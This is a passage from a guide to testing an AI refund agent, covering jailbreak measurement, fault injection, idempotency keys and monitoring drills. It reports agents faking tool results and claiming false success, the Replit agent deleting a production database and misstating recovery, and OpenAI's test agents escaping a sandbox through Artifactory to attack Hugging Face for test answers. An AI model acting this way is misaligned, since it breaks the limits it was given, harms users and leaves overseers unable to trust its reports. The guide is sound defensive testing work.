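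The Opus 5 browser result is another example. No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumptions behind all these calculations. They learn from each refusal, so later attempts aren't independent of earlier ones. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse or sell it, and its success rate may be close to 100%.

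*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a research non-profit, shows how much expert guidance can improve attacks on a model. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 attacks assembled at random from a collection of public techniques produced 18 universal jailbreaks (under 2%), while 500 assembled from the same collection with expert guidance produced 231 (46%).

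Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For randomly assembled attacks of this kind, 1,000 failures put the success rate below about 0.3%. They don't limit what a new technique could achieve, which is why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. Both searches also tested chat safeguards rather than tools.

A test report on the refund agent should therefore state who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they had, whether they could see the agent's replies, and whether they could adapt their attacks in response. The report can usefully state "no successes in 300 runs of 20 published attacks", but that result does not support the broader claim that the agent resists prompt injection.

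### Automated attackers

Hundreds of runs per case are too many to do by hand, so teams use software. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit sends attacks to a target and scores its responses. A tester can supply prepared prompts or have a second language model write them. PyRIT can also rephrase or translate the prompts automatically, and continue over several turns when the target refuses.

PyRIT's standard scoring works on text, so the shop's engineers would have to connect PyRIT to the test mailbox, reset the database before each run, and write a scorer that reads the payment records. This work may take longer than writing the attacks, but the engineers can reuse the scorer for any attack invented later.

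Automated attackers tend to reuse ideas from their training or their library, so a model trained against one attacker may mostly learn to recognise that attacker's style. To guard against this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data. The shop can do something similar with little effort by withholding some of its attacks from the engineers who adjust the agent's prompt.

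People are still better than software at thinking of abuse that depends on how the business works. A general testing tool will try to make the agent ignore its instructions, but it is less likely to find that the shop's customers can return a bundle one item at a time and keep the discount. A former member of the refunds team could probably list ten such tricks in an afternoon, and the software could then run each one 300 times.

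### Testing when some attacks will always succeed

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. This gives sceptics a serious argument against abuse testing. If a skilled attacker will eventually get through, a low attack success rate in tests may only reassure managers, and the shop would do better to spend the money on hard limits in code.

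Hard limits should come first, as the sceptics say, but code can enforce only rules that the shop can state exactly. The server can check an amount against £200, but it can't tell whether a kettle really arrived cracked. When a decision depends on the agent's judgement, the shop's losses depend on how often dishonest requests succeed. If 500 dishonest emails a day each ask for £80, a 1% success rate costs the shop about £400 a day and a 10% rate costs £4,000. These are estimates for ordinary fraud, and a newly shared trick could raise the success rate overnight.

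Testing also makes easy attacks harder to find, which matters because most fraudsters will not spend weeks on one shop. FAR.AI estimated that its method found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for the two strongest models. The refund agent can hinder attackers further by limiting how many claims each verified customer may make, so that every failed attempt leaves them with fewer tries.

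To test the worst case, the tester can assume that attacks on the model always succeed instead of estimating how often they do. The tester replaces the model with a short script that makes the most damaging calls the agent's permissions allow, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the limits hold, the script can refund only verified customers' own orders, with no more than £200 per order without approval and no more than £20,000 a day in total. Because the script stands in for a completely hijacked model, the result doesn't depend on which attacks the tester knows. The test also takes little effort, because ordinary code decides nearly every outcome.

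The script would miss harm that involves no forbidden call, such as a rude or misleading reply, so the shop still needs tests with the real model. The results of those tests go out of date whenever the model, its prompt or its settings change. In Cisco's study, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in long conversations from 88% to roughly half that. A shop that turned the mode off to save money would be running a much weaker agent under the same model name. The shop should rerun the old attacks after every such change and add new ones as competitions and real fraudsters produce them.

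## Failure testing: what the agent does when a tool breaks

A refund can go wrong even when the customer is honest, the credential is valid and the model behaves well. The payment service may stall, the network may drop a reply, or an engineer may revoke a permission halfway through a task. The agent then has to choose its next action based on incomplete or false information. Engineers test that choice by causing such faults on purpose. This technique, called fault injection, is much older than AI agents. One claim to test, taken from the threat model, is that repeating a refund request never causes a second payment.

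### Running a fault-injection test

The tester first writes down what safe behaviour would be. For example, if the reply to a £35 refund request goes missing, the payment records should show exactly one £35 refund in the end. The customer should be told either that the refund has gone through or that the shop is checking.

The tester then chooses a fault and the exact call it will affect, for example "drop the reply to the first `issue_refund` call, after the payment has gone through". If the agent never calls that tool, the fault tests nothing. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) removed a tool that the reference solution needed, but the fault took effect in only 71% of runs because the agents sometimes took another route. The log should therefore record whether each fault took effect.

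The tester inserts the fault using a proxy, a small program placed between the agent and the tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one called MCP-Injector. The agent connects to MCP-Injector as if it were the tool's server, and MCP-Injector forwards calls to the real server. It can delay or alter a reply, return an error or never answer, without any changes to the agent or the tool. In some runs, the proxy should pass everything through unchanged, to confirm that its presence alone doesn't affect the results.

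The tester runs the case many times with the fault and many times without it, because agents vary from run to run. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only one of the study's four faults, the missing tool, was clearly harmful, though all four would have looked harmful if fault-free runs were assumed to always end in the same state.

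The tester then allows time for any unfinished request to complete and judges the result from the payment records, as in abuse testing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) examined 1,279 runs in which an agent had carried out an action twice. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed.

Finally, the tester removes the fault, resets the test data and processes an ordinary refund to check whether a stuck request or a tripped safeguard is still affecting the system. After developers repair a problem, they need to test the agent against the same fault again. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that records the tools' responses in one run and replays them in the next with a single response altered. Once the agent departs from the recorded path, its calls go to the real tools.

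### The faults worth injecting

The table applies the main classes of fault to the refund tool.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What has happened | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout before the action | No reply | The payment service never acted | Retry under the same identifier |
| Timeout after the action | No reply | The payment service paid £35 | Retry under the same identifier, which returns the original receipt |
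| Timeout during the action | No reply | The payment service will pay in 90 seconds | Retry under the same identifier |
| Partial or malformed result | Half of an order's item list | The lookup worked, but its reply was incomplete | Look the order up again and don't guess the missing price |
| Stale data | An order with no earlier refunds | The shop refunded it an hour ago | The refund server checks the current record |
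| False report of success | "Refund issued" | No money moved | Check the payment record before telling the customer |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests" | Nothing | Wait, then retry a limited number of times |
| Revoked permission | "Access denied" | Someone withdrew the credential | Stop, tell staff and don't look for another route |
| Changed schema | "Unknown field: amount" | A new release renamed the argument | Stop and tell the developers |
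| Approval service outage | No decision | The approval queue is down | Hold every refund that needs approval |

The three timeouts look identical to the agent, but only the first requires a new payment. A test suite needs all three, because an agent that always retries will pass the first and an agent that never retries will pass the other two.

A retry can clear only some faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classes a brief timeout as recoverable, but not a suspended account or a mismatched software version. If a field has been renamed, an agent may be able to work around it by reading the error and correcting its arguments, which Li counts as the right recovery. This is risky for payments. If the new field counts pence instead of pounds, an agent that enters "35" to refund £35 will refund only 35p.

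The approval outage mainly tests the refund server. If the server can't reach the approval service, it must hold the refund, but a developer may have written it to continue after an error so that customers don't have to wait. The design in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) goes further by making an agent pause all governed actions while it can't reach the service that authorises them. When the agent reconnects, it compares the current rules with the ones it last received and redoes any work that a change affects. At the shop, this would prevent a refund prepared under Monday's limit from going out after the limit is lowered on Tuesday.

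### One refund, two payments

Suppose the agent requests a £35 refund for the cracked kettle and the payment succeeds, but the network loses the reply. An idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with the request, can prevent a retry from costing the shop another £35. The payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

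| Time | Event | Total paid without a key | Total paid with the key `claim-88` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent requests a £35 refund on order 1043 | £0 | £0 |
| 10:00:02 | The service pays, and the network drops its reply | £35 | £35 |
| 10:00:30 | The application reports a timeout to the agent | £35 | £35 |
| 10:00:41 | The agent sends the request again | £70 | £35, and the agent gets the original receipt |

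None of the shop's other limits would stop the second payment. The refunds total £70, which is less than the £80 the customer paid for the order and well below both the £200 approval limit and the daily cap.

A model can defeat the key in several ways. It may generate a new one for the retry, as Li saw agents do by adding "-retry1" to the old one. It may omit the key from the first attempt, in which case the service can't recognise the second as a repeat. It may also change the arguments. For example, the agent might reread the email after the timeout and decide to include £5 for postage, raising the payment from £35 to £40. If the application computes the key from the arguments, the new amount produces a different key and the customer receives both payments, £75 in total.

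The service should reject a request that reuses the key but changes the amount. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) specifies that a matching duplicate gets the stored receipt, while a changed request under the same identifier fails. A service that compared only the keys would return the original receipt for £35, and the agent might then promise the customer £40.

It's safest for ordinary code to create the key, store it with the claim before the first attempt, and never show it to the model. One key per order would be too broad, because the customer may later have a valid claim for the lamp in the same parcel. The refund server also has to pass the key on to the payment service. If the server only detects repeated calls from the agent, its own retry to the payment service could still issue the refund twice.

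### How often agents duplicate actions

Li measured duplicates in LIMBO, a simulated set of services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models and twelve kinds of fault, and Li graded every run from a record of what took effect. Refunds in LIMBO are idempotent by design, so its emails and tickets resemble the shop's refund tool more closely than its refunds do.

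The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the service had completed the action but its reply was lost. They usually checked the records before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again.

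The model can't fully solve the second problem by being careful. Suppose that in one case the payment service never received the request, and in another it received the request and will pay in two minutes. In both cases the agent sees a timeout, then a record with no refund. Because the agent can't tell the cases apart, if it retries in the first it must also retry in the second, where the service then pays twice.

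Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. An hour's wait succeeded in only 84% of these runs, and the runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes. Idempotency keys succeeded in 92% of runs and took under a minute.

Li also changed the tools so that every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted a key. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, pooled across Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

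| Fault | Few tools accept keys | All accept keys | All accept keys, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply timed out | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Action completed, server reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Batch half completed | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Action still in progress after a timeout | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

When a request was still in progress after a timeout, the agent retried with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries produced a duplicate. The agent invented a new key in only two retries, but both produced duplicates because the new key removed the protection.

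Software between the model and the tool can also cause harm. Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically, without reporting the first failure to the model. When Li added such retries to tools that mostly lacked keys, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should therefore inject the fault between the refund server and the payment service as well as between the agent and the refund server, and count the requests that arrive.

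The low rates are also partly due to an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that the agent could have resolved by checking the records. A customer's email won't include this reminder, so the shop should leave it out of the test unless it is in the agent's permanent instructions.

### Faults that arrive as ordinary results

Kraishan compared visible tool failures, such as timeouts, with silent ones, where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, like a list with one item missing. The experiment used 24 tasks and three pairs of models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with a visible error and 59% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of runs where the call had succeeded, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values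 by chance.

An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. These models are also no longer the strongest available. Other work points in the same direction, though. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents through 120 fault scenarios, and the best agent passed 105 while the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong result.

More deliberation did not help Kraishan's agents. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, detected faults 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no measurable difference either.

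The refund tool's most troublesome quiet fault is a false report of success, because the customer would wait for money that never arrives. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a close equivalent in the airline half of τ-bench. When the agent asked to change a reservation, the tool reported success without changing anything. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for example by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

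The models differed widely in how often they checked the false report. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread the reservation and was misled in all 30. In a paired test with four of the models, removing a cue that prompted agents to look again increased the number misled from 76 of 115 to all 115.

In 17 of the 101 misled runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation, and in 14 of those it still claimed at the end that the change had worked. A failure test should record when, if ever, the agent saw the contrary evidence, because an agent that never looked needs a forced check, and one that saw the evidence but still claimed success needs a rule in code. For the refund tool, the application could send the "your refund is on its way" message itself, and only after it finds the payment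 in the records.

### Workarounds, invented results and loops

Conventional software usually responds to a fault in the way its programmer chose, by retrying, reporting an error or crashing. An agent can also improvise. If the refund tool is down, the agent might offer the customer a voucher, ask another agent to pay, or write that the refund is complete. Testers can't list every workaround beforehand, so they need to compare all the records the agent could have changed, including outgoing emails, with those from a fault-free run.

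An agent sometimes invents a result it failed to get from a tool. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent with a unit-conversion tool worked out every conversion from memory. The language model that graded the runs gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Such answers appeared in 27 of 450 runs with faults and 21 of 450 without, so faults were not the main cause. Although an invented conversion may be correct, an invented refund confirmation reports a payment that nobody has made.

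Agents can also keep retrying without making progress. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12% to 22% of runs, depending on the fault, but they repeated an identical call that many times in fewer than 2%. A loop detector that checks only for identical calls would therefore miss most of this behaviour, so the shop should count attempts per claim instead.

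The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how such loops could spread through a group of agents. In their hypothetical scenario, a small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some tools then fail, agents invent the missing outputs, and other agents accept these as true. To check for this, the tester injects a fault into one agent's tool and traces the resulting wrong value through the other agents. If the refund agent reports a payment that never happened, the accounts agent should find no matching transaction and refuse to record the payment.

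### Testing the safeguards themselves

Safeguards against faults rarely activate in normal operation, so a broken one can go unnoticed for months. Each safeguard needs a test that triggers it.

Stopping when uncertain is a sensible default, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person in such cases. In Li's tests, the strongest models escalated in 87% of runs where a fault left the action done, half done or still in progress and the tool offered no way to check what had happened. When a check was available, they mostly relied on it instead, even when it couldn't yet show the latest actions, and they produced more duplicates.

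One safety layer made this worse. It came with a promise that every action would be verified before a retry, but its check couldn't detect requests still in progress. With the layer on, GPT-6 Sol escalated in 3% of runs with such requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Testers should therefore run each fault with the safeguard on and off, and check how both the agent and the safeguard behave.

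Retry limits need testing across the whole chain. If the agent, the application and the refund server each make up to three attempts, a single refund can produce 27 requests. The agent makes 10,000 calls a day, or about 417 an hour on average, so if everything it uses failed for an hour, its calls could generate over 11,000 requests and delay the recovery. A limit can also be too tight. Kraishan stopped every run at 15 tool calls, and 23% of fault-free runs reached that cap.

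A circuit breaker is code that blocks further calls to a service after a set number of failures, then lets a trial call through to see whether the service has recovered. A tester checks it by disabling the payment service for ten minutes and confirming that the calls stop. The agent should still answer questions about deliveries. When the service returns, the tester checks that the held refunds go out gradually and only once each.

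Rollback and backups need a full rehearsal, because a backup file that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable. Restoring a backup can also cause duplicate refunds. If the shop restores its order database at noon from a midnight copy, the database loses its record of the morning's refunds, though customers still have the money. The agent will see those orders as unrefunded and may refund them again. If the idempotency keys were in the same database, the morning's keys are lost too. The recovery procedure must keep the refund tool off until someone has reconciled the orders with the payment company's records, and the rehearsal should include at least one refund made after the backup.

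### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted live data and then gave its user false information about recovering it. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after he had worked with it for nine days. The Register's report, stored in the AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025), includes his claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

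The agent had been able to run a destructive command on a production database without any tool breaking, and its instructions were the only safeguard. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and wrote, "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

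Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the interview credits Replit, but both agree that the data was recovered. The agent's mistake still reached the press. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, and also that the chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed that the company had backups.

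Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking live code. The separation is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. The announcement alone doesn't show that the separation works, but a tester could check by having the agent delete a table in development and confirming that the production copy is unchanged.

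A rehearsal would also have shown Lemkin in advance that rollback worked. Jack Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about distributed systems, points out that Lemkin got his data back only because he went against the agent's advice. He also describes a case from a few days later, when Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. The people who run an agent need written recovery instructions that they have tried themselves, so that they don't have to ask the agent that caused the damage how to undo it.

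### Whether simulated faults predict real ones

Iannillo and colleagues made the most serious attempt to base simulated faults on real ones. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify them. Of the reported failures it could fully classify, 71% were visible errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed them.

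Injecting faults in these proportions cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three kinds of agent software. The larger model withstood the faults no better than the smaller one.

Kraishan's results look much milder. The studies scored success differently, but how long the faults lasted probably explains much of the gap. Most of Kraishan's faults occurred once and then cleared, so an agent could try again. The exception was the missing tool, which retrying can't restore, and it reduced recovery from 63% to 40%. An agent's score under faults therefore means little unless the report states how long the faults lasted.

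A task that takes more tool calls is also more likely to meet a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its fault rate to each tool call. At a rate of 10%, a refund that takes four calls has a 34% chance of meeting at least one fault (1 − 0.9⁴), if faults are independent. Real faults cluster, so the shop would have fewer days with faults than this suggests, but more faults on those days.

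Even a mix of faults based on real reports doesn't measure how often tools fail in use, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on the second attempt. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix as a stress test, not a basis for certification. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were temporary or intermittent.

Simulated faults therefore provide good evidence of how an agent and its safeguards respond to a particular failure, but they don't reliably predict how much failures will cost the shop in a year. Replaying the shop's own incidents can improve that prediction. For example, if the payment company's replies went missing for 20 minutes last March, the test suite should include an outage of the same length with the same error messages.

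### Testing on the live system

Some faults appear only in production, where the payment service has real delays and the network has real settings, so engineers run some chaos tests of conventional software on the live service. Iannillo and colleagues recommend their fault injector only for staging, a test copy of the system used before release. Staging is the right place to start testing a tool that moves money.

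A live test is defensible if the agent has already handled the same fault in staging, the worst outcome is small and reversible, and someone can stop the test immediately. The shop could delay order lookups for 1% of emails for ten minutes, since the worst likely result is a slow reply. It shouldn't drop payment confirmations for real customers, who might receive two refunds and have to return one.

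The shop can still test a lost payment reply against the real service. An employee buys something for £1 with their own card and asks the agent for a refund. The tester lets the refund through, discards the reply on the shop's side of the connection, and waits for the agent to retry. If the idempotency key works, the employee's bank statement shows one refund of £1. If it doesn't, the statement shows a second refund and the shop loses £1.

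## Monitoring validation: checking that harm would be noticed and stopped

Suppose a fraudster finds wording that persuades the agent to refund undamaged goods. Each refund is for £150 and relates to one of the fraudster's own orders, so the refund server accepts it. The shop now depends on somebody noticing the pattern and switching the tool off. According to the threat model, an unusual run of refunds alerts the person on duty within 15 minutes.

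The shop may have logs, a dashboard and an alert rule, and still have no evidence that harm would be noticed and stopped. In monitoring validation, the tester gathers that evidence by producing known events and checking whether the software and the staff respond. *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a similar distinction in its five levels of maturity. It places alarms on refused tool calls at the fourth level and continuous testing of the controls only at the fifth.

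### One refund through seven links

After a fraudulent refund at 02:10 on a Sunday, seven things have to happen in order before the shop can stop any more. Each can fail even when the others work.

| Link | How it could break at the shop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The refund server logs errors but not successful payments | Compare the agent's log with the server's and the payment company's records |
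| Collected | The program that forwards log entries stopped when a disk filled up | Make a refund on a known order and search for it ten minutes later |
| Matched by a rule | The rule counts refunds per customer, and the fraudster has ten accounts | Seed harmless test events and replay known abuse |
| Sent to a person | The alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads on Sundays | Trigger the alert at an unannounced hour and note who receives it |
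| Understood | The message reads "Rule 14 exceeded" | Show the alert to an employee who didn't write the rule and ask what happened |
| Acted on | The person on duty thinks only a manager may stop refunds | Run a drill and time the decision |
| Tool disabled | The server keeps accepting a revoked credential for an hour | Revoke the credential in a rehearsal and keep trying to use it |

If a monitoring chain has seven links that each work 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the chain works only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Testers can check whether the chain works by testing it end to end, and find what to repair by testing each link separately.

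### What a useful record holds

An investigator who opens the log on Monday morning needs six facts about each refund:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The support agent, its version and the credential it used | Which program made the call? |
| On whose behalf | The customer's verified account | Who benefited? |
| Arguments | Order 1043, £35 | What did the agent request? |
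| Source content | The email and delivery note that the agent had read | What led it to make the request? |
| Approval | "Not required", or an employee's name and the time | Who allowed it? |
| Result | The payment company's receipt number | What took effect? |

Each log entry also needs a time and a claim identifier that every system shares. The idempotency key can serve as this identifier. AWS recommends passing both the agent's identity and the original user's identity with each call. Otherwise every refund in the log appears to come from the same caller, and nobody can tell whether 30 refunds went to one customer or to 30 different customers.

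Source content is easy to leave out of the log because it is bulky and full of personal data. Without it, the investigator can see that the agent paid, but not that a false policy in a delivery note led it to do so. The shop can store each email once, with restricted access and a deletion date, and put only a reference in the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that make useful signals hard to find. They recommend recording tool use and its results in a form that people can read.

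The agent must not be able to change these records. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries before it goes ahead. At the shop, ordinary code should write the entries, and the tester should try to alter and delete one with the agent's own credential.

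### Harm that the agent's log doesn't reveal

The same agencies from the Five Eyes countries warn that tools may act outside the boundary an organisation monitors. The shop's agent might log one call to `issue_refund` and one reply of "success". If the refund server then sends the payment instruction twice, the second payment will not appear in the agent's log. A compromised tool could also copy customer data to an outsider, and a faulty one could leak it by accident.

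The remedy is to compare records from systems that don't depend on each other. Suppose the agent's log lists 400 successful refunds for a day and the payment company lists 403. Software can match them by claim identifier and sort the differences:

| Mismatch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The payment company has a refund that the agent's log lacks | Someone reached the refund server by another route |
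| The agent's log has a success that the payment company lacks | The tool falsely reported success, and a customer is still waiting |
| The payment company has two refunds for one claim | A retry paid twice |
| The amounts differ | A component changed the amount, for example by reading pounds as pence |

Similarly comparing the agent's log with the order database's log would reveal unexplained lookups. To test the comparison, the tester removes one entry from a copy of the agent's log and checks that the software reports the missing entry.

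Records that match each other do not reveal misuse under a trusted identity, as in the agencies' procurement scenario, where normal-looking logs delay detection. When the fraudster persuades the shop's agent to issue a £150 refund, every payment record shows that the verified owner of the order received £150. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has little to detect, because a hijacked agent makes the same kinds of calls as a normal one.

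Evidence of fraud has to come from elsewhere, such as the warehouse's inspection of returned goods or an employee who reads the original emails. The shop could have someone review 100 random refunds a week. If 2% of refunds are fraudulent, that sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one fraudulent refund (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), although the reviewer still has to recognise it. A weekly review is too slow to stop a fraud in progress, but it can reveal a kind of fraud that the shop's alert rules don't cover.

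### Seeded events and replayed abuse

A seeded event is a harmless imitation of abuse that a tester creates at a known time. For the refund tool, an employee uses the shop's own payment cards to buy five items at £110 each under invented names. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the employee emails the agent claiming that all five arrived broken. The money returns to the shop, apart from card fees. If the agent turns down any of the claims, a script can make the refund calls instead, since the purpose is to test the monitoring. The tester then checks how far each refund got along the chain.

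The test orders shouldn't carry a label that the alert rules can detect. Developers sometimes exclude test accounts from alerts, so a labelled order might not test the rules at all. The tester keeps a private list of the order numbers instead. One senior employee knows about the exercise and can stop staff from calling the police. Afterwards, someone has to confirm that no one dismissed a real alert as part of the test.

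If the monitoring catches all 29 seeded frauds, the team can use the 3/n rule to be 95% confident that it detects at least about 90% of similar frauds. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of fraud.

Replaying known abuse takes less work. The team can take records of successful attacks from the abuse tests, including claims split into several refunds, and run them through the alert rules on a copy of the log system. It should also run an ordinary week's records to check for false alarms, since a rule that flags every refund would catch every fraud but also flag every legitimate claim. Replay tests only the rules, not whether an alert would reach the person on duty.

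### Why most alerts can be false

Even an apparently accurate monitor can bury its users in false alarms. The shop's agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day. Suppose five of them are abusive, and the monitor flags 90% of abusive calls and 1% of legitimate ones:

- It flags 4.5 of the five abusive calls on average.
- It flags about 100 of the 9,995 legitimate calls.
- Only 4.5 of about 104 alerts are real, or roughly 4%.

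Checking the alerts at ten minutes each would take more than 17 hours of work a day. Staff would see about 22 false alarms for every real one and might well start closing alerts unread. That would break the fifth link in the chain, even with the software working as designed.

Catching all five abusive calls would raise the share of alerts that are real only to about 5%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of legitimate calls instead would raise it to 31%. The shop could also monitor only refunds. If refunds make up 400 of the 10,000 calls and include all the abuse, a monitor with the original error rates would raise about four false alarms a day, and more than half of its alerts would be real.

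The choice of alert rule can matter as much as accuracy on single calls. Suppose the 400 honest refunds arrive at random throughout the day, one in ten is for more than £100, and a fraudster obtains a £150 refund every three minutes. A rule that fires on the ninth refund within 15 minutes would take about 15 minutes to detect the fraud, and honest refunds would trigger it about 25 times a day. A rule that fires on the fourth refund above £100 within 15 minutes would detect the fraud after nine minutes, with about one false alarm every three days. In practice, honest refunds come in bunches, for instance after a bad delivery, so the shop should measure the false-alarm rate on its own records.

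A tripwire avoids most of this problem. It is a decoy, such as a fake order or credential, that no legitimate process has reason to use, so almost any use of it deserves an alert. The shop could plant a fake customer's order in its database, and an intruder going through the orders by number would soon reach it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI announced in a technical report that it was adding tripwires to its research systems. It said it was also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

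### What delay costs

At 20 fraudulent refunds an hour and £150 each, the shop loses £3,000 an hour.

| Time until refunds stop | Fraudulent refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | £750 |
| 1 hour | 20 | £3,000 |
| 6 hours | 120 | £18,000 |

The £20,000 daily cap would halt the fraud within 6 hours and 40 minutes, unless the cap resets during that time. If it resets at midnight and the fraud begins at 8 p.m., the fraudster could take £12,000 before midnight and another £20,000 before staff arrive at 9 a.m. Reaching the cap should therefore trigger its own alert.

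Detection latency, the time from the harmful action to the alert, is only part of the delay before the harm stops. If the alert comes after 15 minutes and someone decides to stop the refunds 45 minutes later, the refunds still run for an hour and cost £3,000. The shop should add a time limit for stopping refunds to its claim, such as "and refunds stop within a further 15 minutes".

A response drill measures that number. The tester triggers an alert without warning, at night or on a weekend, and records when the alert went out, when someone opened it, when they decided what to do and when the last refund went through. The slowest drill is more informative than the average because a fraudster can choose when to attack.

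People hesitate most when they are unsure whether an alert is real, so the shop should decide beforehand what staff do when in doubt. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the Hugging Face intrusion. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The shop could tell the person on duty to send all refunds to staff for approval if they cannot rule out fraud within 15 minutes. A mistaken pause would make honest customers wait a few hours.

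AWS warns that a runaway agent can affect other systems before people intervene, particularly where the owner treats rate limits only as a way to save money. The refund server could therefore hold automatic refunds itself whenever a reliable rule fires, until a person releases them.

Stopping the agent also needs to be rehearsed. The tester revokes the agent's credential and tries to use it every few seconds until the server refuses. Even then, temporary tokens that the server issued earlier may still work, and queued refunds may still go out. Another service may stop working because it depends on the same credential. It is better to find these problems at a quiet time, with a tested rollback available, than during a fraud.

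### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on agents that it intended to keep off the internet. They could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get out, and then attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives this sequence of events, in universal time:

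| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
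| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
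| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion |

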